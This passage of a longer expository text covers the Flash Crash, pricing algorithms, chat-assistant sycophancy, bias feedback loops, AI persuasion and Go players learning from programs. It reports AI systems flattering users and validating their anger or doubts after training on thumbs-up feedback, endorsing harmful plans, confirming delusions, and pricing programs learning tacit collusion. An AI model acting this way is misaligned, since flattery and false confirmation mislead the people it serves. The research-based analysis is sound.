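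High-frequency traders are the other main group suspected of causing the crash. Berman found that 17 of them accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the money traded in the share market, about as much as on other days. Shortly before 2:45, their programs went from neutral to selling more than they bought, much like the market as a whole. He rejected both the view that they had forced prices down and the view that they had steadied them.

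In 2015, the police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' home near London. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Borch notes that people still dispute whether his orders could have caused such a crash.

The official report and the study by Kirilenko and colleagues agree on much, but they are not independent. The report drew on an early version of the study, and Kirilenko and his colleagues had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. The evidence for the sequence of events is strong. It is harder to say how much each participant contributed, because each reacted to the others.

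### Trading among other people's algorithms

A trader does not choose most of the algorithms that affect her. Borch retells a story from *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's 2014 book about high-frequency trading. Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada, kept getting slightly worse prices than those on his screen and concluded that faster programs were trading ahead of his orders. His bank built a system to remove their advantage, but he had trouble interesting investors in it until the Flash Crash, when they suddenly began calling him.

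Lewis's claim that such trading rigs the market is controversial. The E-mini data support the milder claim that high-frequency traders often bought the last contracts on offer at a price just before it rose, and slower traders then had to pay more. Katsuyama could see the effect in his own results but not the programs that caused it, and studying his own software more closely would not have revealed them.

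Borch interviewed about 30 people in the business, including traders, company heads and exchange officials, mostly in the spring of 2016. He argues that the Flash Crash did limited economic damage, far less than the 1987 crash. In his view, people still talk about the Flash Crash because it fits old fears of technology and of crowds. This is a useful corrective, but not every such episode ends with a recovery. In August 2012, the firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error in its own trading algorithm.

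### Was it a normal accident?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are prone to accidents that no single failure explains. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. Two conditions make them likely. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Coupling in this sense differs from the coupling between one person and one machine.

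The Flash Crash meets the condition of complexity because the fund's program responded to volume, the volume depended on other traders' programs, and falling prices drove away potential buyers. Those buyers did not understand what was happening. Even afterwards, the SEC needed three months to assemble the data on shares, because each exchange kept its records differently.

Coupling was tight too, since prices could fall by 1 per cent in half a second. But the pause shows that a market can have more slack if someone can stop trading. A single rule was enough for the E-mini because all trading in it took place on one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges, so a halt on one mainly sent orders to the others.

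The day fits Perrow's theory less well in one respect. The accidents he describes typically start with small failures, such as a valve that sticks, but on 6 May the fund's program sold the share of volume it was supposed to sell, and the high-frequency traders kept within their usual limits. The lack of a price limit on the sale of $4.1 billion of futures could itself be called a failure, and a limit might well have prevented this particular crash. But it would not have brought back the buyers who had left since the morning, and another large seller could have met the same problem.

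### First-, second- and third-order differences

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) draw on several traditions, including actor-network theory, to argue more broadly that one cannot deduce what a group of people and machines will do from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. The E-mini records illustrate this, because the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern on 6 May as on the three days before, but only 6 May ended in a crash.

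Outcomes that we "cannot deduce" in this sense can still be analysed. Someone could have foreseen that these traders would not absorb the fund's sale, but would have needed to know how few contracts the traders would hold, how many the fund was about to sell, and how one affected the other.

Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways in which machines change what a group does. First-order differences arise because machines behave differently from people, even if nobody knows the machines are there. For example, trading programs tend to react alike to the same public information, so their trades are more similar than those of human traders, and many programs may sell at once.

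Second-order differences arise because people treat machines differently than they treat each other, and because machines also interact with one another. In experiments, people cooperate less when they know their partner is a bot, a program that acts on its own. *The Human in the Machine* (Yasseri, 2025) describes a study in which participants were more likely to exploit an AI partner labelled as female, even when it had behaved helpfully.

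Third-order differences arise when the presence of machines, or even the suspicion of it, changes how people treat one another. In some experimental markets, human traders acted more rationally when trading programs were present, and price bubbles were smaller. On 6 May, by contrast, human buyers stayed away from human sellers because they suspected that prices might be the result of a computer error. The three categories help to identify where an effect arises, but not to predict whether it will be good or bad.

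### Bots that help groups and bots that hinder them

Random behaviour by a machine can help a group solve a problem. Suppose that people in a network each have to pick a colour that none of their neighbours has. Someone who clashes with nobody has no reason to change, even if her choice makes the puzzle impossible for people further away. The group can therefore get stuck even though most of its members are content. A neighbour who occasionally picks a colour at random may force her to change hers, which can let the others solve their part of the puzzle.

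Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested bots of this sort in network experiments, which Tsvetkova and colleagues summarise. Bots that acted with a little randomness and occupied central positions helped groups coordinate faster, especially when solutions were hard to find. They reduced deadlocks between people as well as deadlocks involving the bots. The bots helped even when participants knew they were interacting with machines.

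Takko and colleagues (2021) found the opposite with bots that had learned from human behaviour. In a game about forming groups, these bots processed information less efficiently than people and adapted more slowly. Mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups. This suggests that bots that imitate people without adapting like them can be worse partners for people than bots that don't try to imitate them.

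The results for cooperation are also mixed. In games where everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains more by holding back, people often wait for others to contribute first. Suri and Watts (2011) found that a few hidden bots that always cooperated could encourage people to do the same, particularly when the bots were spread widely through the network. But people who see many cooperators around them are more tempted to exploit them. In another experiment, hidden cooperative bots did not help even though they were well spread out, but one openly identified bot did, by proposing links between people who cooperated and leaving out those who did not. Changing who dealt with whom seems to have been more effective than setting a good example.

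Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that regulators should pay attention to the variety of machines in a system. Their best example is Wikipedia, where volunteers and bots remove vandalism. When an important anti-vandalism bot failed, other bots and human editors eventually caught up, though more slowly than usual. They worked in different ways and at different speeds, so the same fault did not stop them all. The slower repairs were also tolerable because a vandalised article can be left for an hour. A market that loses its buyers within minutes needs a pause in trading as well as a variety of machines.

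### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' pricing programs can also produce an outcome that nobody arranged, even when there is no sudden disturbance. Many firms use software to set prices or recommend them to a manager. Some of this software learns by trying different prices and repeating the most profitable ones.

If two petrol stations use such programs, one that cuts its price wins customers only until the other cuts too, and then both earn less. After many rounds, each program may settle on a high price because cuts have raised its earnings only briefly. In simulations reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues, learning programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. In laboratory markets with few sellers, they often kept prices higher than people did. Sellers also colluded more, meaning that they held back from undercutting one another, when people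 competed with such a program than when all the sellers were people.

Studies of the German petrol market and of online shops suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, though they are observational and so provide weaker evidence about causes than the experiments. Algorithms can also help consumers by responding quickly to changes in demand or by removing pricing errors, so using more of them does not always raise prices.

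If a manager approves each price, she and the program make the decision together. She can check whether a recommendation is profitable for her firm, and it probably is. But she can't tell from it whether her rival's program has learned the same strategy, and she has made no agreement that an investigator could find. An automatic pause would not help, because it reacts to sudden movements, not to a price that stays a few cents too high for years.

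## Chat assistants and personal judgement

A chat assistant's advice depends much more on the person who asks than the output of a pricing program or X-ray software does. A pricing program gives every manager who enters the same data the same price, whatever she hoped to hear, and software that marks chest X-rays works from the image, whatever the radiologist thinks of it. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their mother, stays away from the sister's birthday party, and then asks an assistant whether that was right. The assistant has only her account of the quarrel, and she may have left out what she said first.

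She also chooses the question. She can ask for a judgement ("Was I wrong to stay away?") or ask for help that already assumes one ("How do I tell her that she hurt me?"). The assistant can also change the question, for example by describing her absence as "setting a boundary". If she dislikes the reply, she can argue, add details or ask again, and each new reply depends on what she has written so far, whereas a judge cannot change a risk score by arguing.

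Conversation can make advice much better, because the assistant can ask about circumstances that a form would leave out. But a second opinion is most useful when it is partly independent of the first, and when a woman asks about a dispute with her sister, the assistant's opinion is based on her own account. There is also no later evidence, such as a biopsy or court record, to show which sister was right.

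### How a small bias grows

The clearest experiments on how a machine changes a person's own judgement did not involve chat assistants. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of studies with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. This small bias shrank with practice.

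The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. The program classified 65 per cent of new groups of faces as "more sad".

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Only 63 per cent of them were correct, so the faces poorly predicted what a participant would say. A program that cannot predict an answer from the faces is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers, switching just enough of them to create the same small bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

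Next, 50 new people did the task alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more groups of faces. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could change their mind, which they did in about a third of the disagreements. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's, rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last.

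The researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the program. These people had studied the first group's answers and said "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. The researchers misled two further groups of participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in their own first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
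|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | Rose from 51% to 61% | 33% |
| Program | Person | Rose from 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | Program | Rose from 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | Averaged 51%, no clear rise | 11% |

The program and people had different effects partly because the program's answers were more biased, and the label also mattered. Answers from people had no measurable effect on later judgements when participants knew their source, but increased the bias when participants thought a program had produced them. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments on personnel decisions, however, the label made no difference. Perhaps people expect a computer to be good at averaging faces but not at assessing colleagues.

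An accurate machine can improve judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one, and always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about 2 points. Glickman and Sharot calculated that these two algorithms had influenced participants equally, relative to their starting point, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

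They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. After seeing these images, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

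These results complicate the advice to record a person's opinion before she sees the machine's output. After months of using the software, a radiologist's first opinion may already reflect some of its bias or accuracy. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether such effects persist.

### A model that pleased its users

A chat assistant can also pick up a user's bias during a conversation. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them even when that makes answers less accurate or advice worse. It came to wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its assistant ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version's sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500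 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause lay partly in how developers train such models. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, scoring methods rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval makes a model more likely to agree. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

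OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and asking users whether they like a model does not reveal whether they like it for a bad reason. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

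### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who seek advice. They tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

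That figure alone does not prove sycophancy. A model that answered at random would also have sided with the writer half the time, and posts of this kind cannot show whether models also wrongly condemn people. General requests for advice provide better evidence. Human advisers endorsed the writer's action in 39 per cent of these cases, and the models endorsed it far more often. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set of harmful plans, one of which was to put a former supervisor's signature on a document.

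To study the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The model approved of what some of them had done and disapproved in the other cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who received approval rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others, and half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

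In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault, and each read a single reply that was either critical or approving. The effects were larger. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

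Participants thought the approving replies were better, trusted them more and were more inclined to come back for similar advice. They described the approving model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Those who were told that a reply came from an AI thought less of it than those who were told it came from a person, but it affected their view of the dispute just as much. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to that view either.

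The comparison had no neutral conversation, which is an important weakness. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the instructions for the live chats told the approving model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the critical model to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between approval and condemnation, but not how much of it came from the approval. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

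The experiments also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts. If the woman did nothing wrong and apologises because of a machine's criticism, her judgement has not improved. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because the forum's users had judged who was at fault. All three experiments measured what people said or wrote shortly afterwards, not whether they made up with anyone.

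Still, the experiments show that agreement can make people more confident without giving them any new information. The earlier equations explain why this added confidence brings no gain in accuracy. If an assistant always repeats the user's opinion, the two never disagree, so it cannot correct her mistakes. As long as she sticks to her opinion, the pair is exactly as accurate as she is alone.

The approving replies mentioned the other person, and how that person might see things, less often. This suggests that better advice might include the other person's view. An assistant could ask the woman what her sister expected of her that day without ruling on who was right, though Cheng and colleagues did not test such an assistant.

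### When user and chatbot confirm each other

An approving reply may matter more if the user builds on it. Dohnány and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process "bidirectional belief amplification". For example, a man writes that his neighbour may be watching him, and the chatbot replies that his concern is understandable. Feeling surer, the man writes that the neighbour *is* watching him. The chatbot adapts to the conversation so far, so it treats the surveillance as a fact and discusses what the neighbour might want. The man takes this as confirmation from an intelligent outsider, though the idea was his own.

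*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues mean that a chatbot can play the part of someone who believes the delusion, though they do not claim that it literally believes anything. They support their account with a simulation and earlier experiments on biased AI systems that were not chatbots. A simulation can show how such a conversation might develop, but not whether it makes a person ill.

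The clinical evidence consists mainly of case reports. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes people whose psychotic symptoms seemed to begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use. Many of them already had mental health problems. Such reports cannot establish whether chatbot use contributed to the symptoms, because someone who is becoming unwell may sleep less, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more. They also leave out users who had similar conversations and stayed well, so they cannot show how large the risk is.

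*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison itself. In the classical account, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close who is not psychotic. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and the user may be more seriously ill than the second person in the classical cases. The diagnosis is also contested, and the latest editions of the two main diagnostic manuals no longer list it separately. More importantly, nobody knows what most people in the reported cases are suffering from, because systematic research is lacking.

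The loop is plausible because researchers have observed effects similar to each step, with models affirming users and affirmed users becoming more certain. Researchers have not proven that the loop causes psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Case reports cannot show how often conversations go wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Claude's maker, Anthropic, at the time of the study. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

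On this definition, losing a skill is a problem only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, know what matters to them or act on it. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where he is and can go where he wants. Bainbridge worried instead about what happens when the equipment fails.

The researchers could seldom tell what a user's values were, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate each from "none" to "severe". They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

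| Form | What it means | Most common pattern | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The assistant confirms what the user already thinks | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | The assistant passes judgement on someone's character | None detected |
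| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant | The assistant writes a complete message for the user to send | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe form, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who discuss personal matters.

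In some of the worst conversations, the assistant treated technical glitches and chance encounters as proof of a conspiracy and used words like "CONFIRMED". In others, users sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant had written and regretted it at once, typically with reactions like "It wasn't me". Mostly, users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. The assistant rarely invented false information.

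These conversations are better evidence than the simulation for the kind of loop Dohnány and colleagues describe. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these users might have reached the same beliefs by themselves or on an internet forum.

The rates could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with those of human readers and found that over 95 per cent were within one level of each other on the four-level scale. This is good overall agreement, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. However, people often regret a message without going back to tell the assistant, and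 those who still hold a false belief do not know there is anything to report. The researchers therefore think that the figures for harm that had occurred are probably too low.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up clicks than average. They also became more common in the feedback that users sent between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This may reflect changes in the models, in people's trust or in who chose to send feedback. The high approval also has an innocent explanation, since a shy person may be glad of a complete script for a difficult call. But a rating given before the call cannot show whether she will still be glad of the script afterwards.

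### Cognitive surrender and belief offloading

A person may also stop thinking a question through because an answer is available. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial reasoning outside the brain, which can inform the other two or replace them.

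They tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

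Participants used the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were right 25 percentage points more often than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was correct, and 15 points less often when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers combined with feedback removed the pattern. It was stronger in people who trusted AI more and in those who enjoyed hard thinking less.

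The 15-point drop is a clear case of automation bias and stronger evidence of surrender than the 25-point rise. Someone who checks a correct answer before accepting it also improves, so the rise does not show that people stopped thinking.

Surrender can still improve results on average. If the effects from the first experiment held generally, participants with the chatbot would do better than those without it whenever it was right on more than 37.5 per cent of questions, the rate at which the gains and losses cancel out (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). Current assistants are right far more often than that on many factual questions. Surrender is dangerous on questions that they usually get wrong, or whose answers depend on something only the user knows.

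Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave consider System 3 as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Their experiments cannot establish this. People in short online tests often copied a chatbot's answers to puzzles, but that is little evidence of how much they would let it decide about a marriage or a job. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from the ordinary use of tools such as calculators, but someone who copies a chatbot's answer with good reason to trust it may be doing much the same thing as someone using a calculator.

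Copying an answer is different from coming to believe it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines belief offloading as using outside resources to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief, whether deliberately or not. The process begins when a user reads an opinion in an assistant's output and ends when she holds it as her own and it shapes how she thinks about other things. For example, a woman might ask an assistant what adult children owe their parents, forget where the answer came from, and still use it to judge her sister years later.

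This definition is broad enough to include what people learn from newspapers, churches and friends, so belief offloading cannot be bad in itself. The paper defines the concept but does not measure how often belief offloading happens. Glickman and Sharot's participants came closer to it than Shaw and Nave's, because their own answers changed before they saw the program's next one. Still, leaning towards "more sad" for part of an hour is very different from holding a belief about family duties.

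### Persuasion in both directions

Chat assistants can also weaken false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which Cheng and colleagues cite, reported that conversations with a language model lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. To do this, the model had to contradict people, which a sycophantic assistant fails to do.

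Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. The humans included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

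The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, experts with coaching could match it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fit this explanation. In one set of large experiments, models persuaded people mainly by packing their answers with facts, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. Experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland also found that models persuaded by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Another study, however, found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better.

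A chat assistant can use facts to lead people towards accurate beliefs or away from them. It can give a man who distrusts a vaccine the results of ten trials and answer each of his objections, but it can also give him ten alarming reports and leave out the trials. Every report may be genuine, and he can't check them as fast as they arrive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive the AI was, which does not show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

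The finding about speed gives designers a reason to follow Bainbridge's advice and slow the machine to a pace that people can follow. An assistant that made three claims and then waited would give its user a better chance to check them, but it would probably also be less persuasive when it was right.

Chatbots that give accurate information can help people reason as well as correct false beliefs. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a chatbot that gave correct answers restored some of the accuracy people lost under time pressure, and increased the gains in accuracy from paying them for right answers. These results show augmentation but not synergy.

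### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI says that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. He said so the day before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the rule was already in place when the company released a model whose behaviour went against it.

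After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if users in trials liked the model. These promises address the failure of April 2025, when the company gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

Tests from around that time show how far models were from meeting such standards. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. They included GPT-5, which OpenAI released after making these promises, but the average does not show how any single model did. Developers have since released several newer generations, so these figures describe the models of 2025, not those now in use.

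Written rules can influence training directly, because developers now also train models on examples generated from them. But Sharma and colleagues point out that human feedback remains central. They also examined a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by predicting which people would prefer. Its developers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, yet it sometimes gave the more disempowering of two replies the higher score.

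Some designers go further and build assistants that disagree on purpose, as the next case describes. A more modest change would be to ask users to rate a response later, instead of with an immediate thumbs-up. A woman who sends her sister a message that an assistant wrote may need a week to find out whether it helped.

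## Go players after AlphaGo and systems built to object

Professional Go players have spent the past decade learning from programs that contradict them. In Go, a board game from China, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with tactics that went against what professionals had learned. Since then, professionals have become measurably better, at least in the opening.

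Before such programs existed, players could check an opinion about a move only against other people's opinions and results. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes one reply in a common opening that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, among the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. A young player who suspected that Go Seigen was wrong had no quick way to find out.

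### Measuring a better move

Win rates cannot show whether professionals as a group are improving, because every win is someone else's loss. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, instead compared each move with the one that a superhuman program would have played in the same position:

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

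The program estimates the player's chance of winning after its own move and after hers. If these are 54 and 50 per cent, the gap is 4 percentage points. Shin and colleagues calculated this gap for 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made in official matches between January 2014 and March 2020. The average was 3.5 points.

From March 2016, Go players could study AlphaGo's games, but these showed only which moves it had made. Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could run, came out in October 2017. It let players enter any position and see their estimated chance of winning after each possible move, along with the moves the program predicted would follow.

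AlphaGo's games made almost no difference to the gap between the players and the program. After October 2017 the gap narrowed clearly, but only in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, it stayed about the same. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning, and had learned little from its actions alone. The timing fits this conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that players memorised answers. They had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games to study, while Leela Zero gave an answer for any position they entered, so memorisation alone would also have led to improvement from October 2017.

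Players also learn from the same program that grades their moves, so a player who copies it scores well even where it is wrong. This matters less in Go than it would elsewhere, because the programs are much stronger than human players. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, no human has passed 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185 (figures from Beheim). Winners' moves also had smaller gaps than losers' moves, as one would expect if the gap measures skill.

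Scientific American describes a later study by Shin and other colleagues of a much longer series of games. The quality of professionals' decisions had stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore, and that exploring may have improved their decisions.

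### Did the players only memorise?

A move that is new to human games may still have been copied from a program, so an increase in novel moves does not prove that players have become more inventive. Players have also improved most early in the game, the part they can prepare at home. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern by comparing 749,190 moves with a program's solutions, and also found that players' moves had come to agree more closely with the program's suggestions.

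*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, examines standard patterns, the sequences of eight alternating moves with which two players divide up a corner. The most popular pattern of recent years had hardly ever appeared before February 2017, when the first strong program became public. Soon afterwards it made up 18.7 per cent of all patterns played. Professionals surely did not all discover it independently. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art and that copying from an answer key is "no longer art", according to a post by the user towforce in a 2026 thread on the TalkChess forum.

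But memory helps only until the opponent does something unexpected. The player then has to know why the memorised moves were good. This may be why the best professionals changed the most. By 2021, when players in the top tenth of the ranking started a pattern, they chose one of the ten most common 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the programs give no reasons, so players need great skill to work out what a suggestion is for and how to continue. The top players may also just have studied harder. Memorising has at least left professionals more time to think, since they now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later, unpredictable part of the game.

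The evidence on that later part is harder to interpret. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. Two of these are strongly linked if an extra stone placed at random tends to change who is likely to control both. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and it is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

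Tension was stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Professionals now seem to leave more fights unresolved at the same time, as Go programs do. But high tension does not prove skill, since beginners and even random moves produce it too. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still far weaker than professionals. Human errors still become more frequent as unresolved fights accumulate.

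If middle-game positions have become harder and players are no further behind the program than before, players may have improved in a way that the gap does not show. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Better moves, fewer kinds of them

Players who learn from similar programs may end up playing alike. In the 15 years before 2017, the four most popular corner patterns together made up about 8 to 13 per cent of the total. Afterwards their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, which equals the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same. That chance rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

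Beheim studied 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and came to a different conclusion. He looked at the first two moves on the whole board, which largely determine what kind of opening follows. Their diversity was lowest in 2012, before any program could beat a top professional, and rose moderately when the superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly changes soon returned to their earlier size. Openings had changed far more in the 1930s, when computers played no part.

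Both results can be true, because players may choose among as many general plans as before and still play out the corners in the same few ways. Beheim's long series also suggests a cause other than AI. Diversity was highest when players belonged to many small communities, and it fell as the internet helped to merge them into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from this that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the program's effect from that of the network through which it spread. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings on a platform decreased as players gained experience with its AI analysis.

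Go programs that learned without any human games still play many of the openings that people had settled on. Through centuries of trial and error, people had evidently got the broad plans about right, and the programs mostly corrected the details. The loss of variety in those details is still a risk, because if the programs misjudge some type of position, players who all learned from them will probably misjudge it too.

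### Why Go is an easy case

A Go player finds out the same day whether she won, and a program can then identify her worst move. Judges and radiologists seldom get such quick and clear feedback. The player and the program also have the same goal, and both have complete information about the position. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a quarrel with her sister has none of these advantages.

Players also have to compete without the program they study with between games, so every tournament tests what they have learned. This makes deskilling less of a danger, because they constantly practise the whole skill.

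In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional broke this rule by secretly using a program in an online tournament match against a leading player, and she later confessed. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 point in that match and 2.4 points in her 51 other professional matches. Many workplaces measure only assisted performance.

### Making people commit first

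Few decisions have Go's advantages, so some designers try to build useful resistance into the system. One method, cognitive forcing, interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think, as a checklist does in an operating theatre. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw its answer at once, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. In the three forcing designs, others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. A further group had no AI. The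 table pools the three designs and covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

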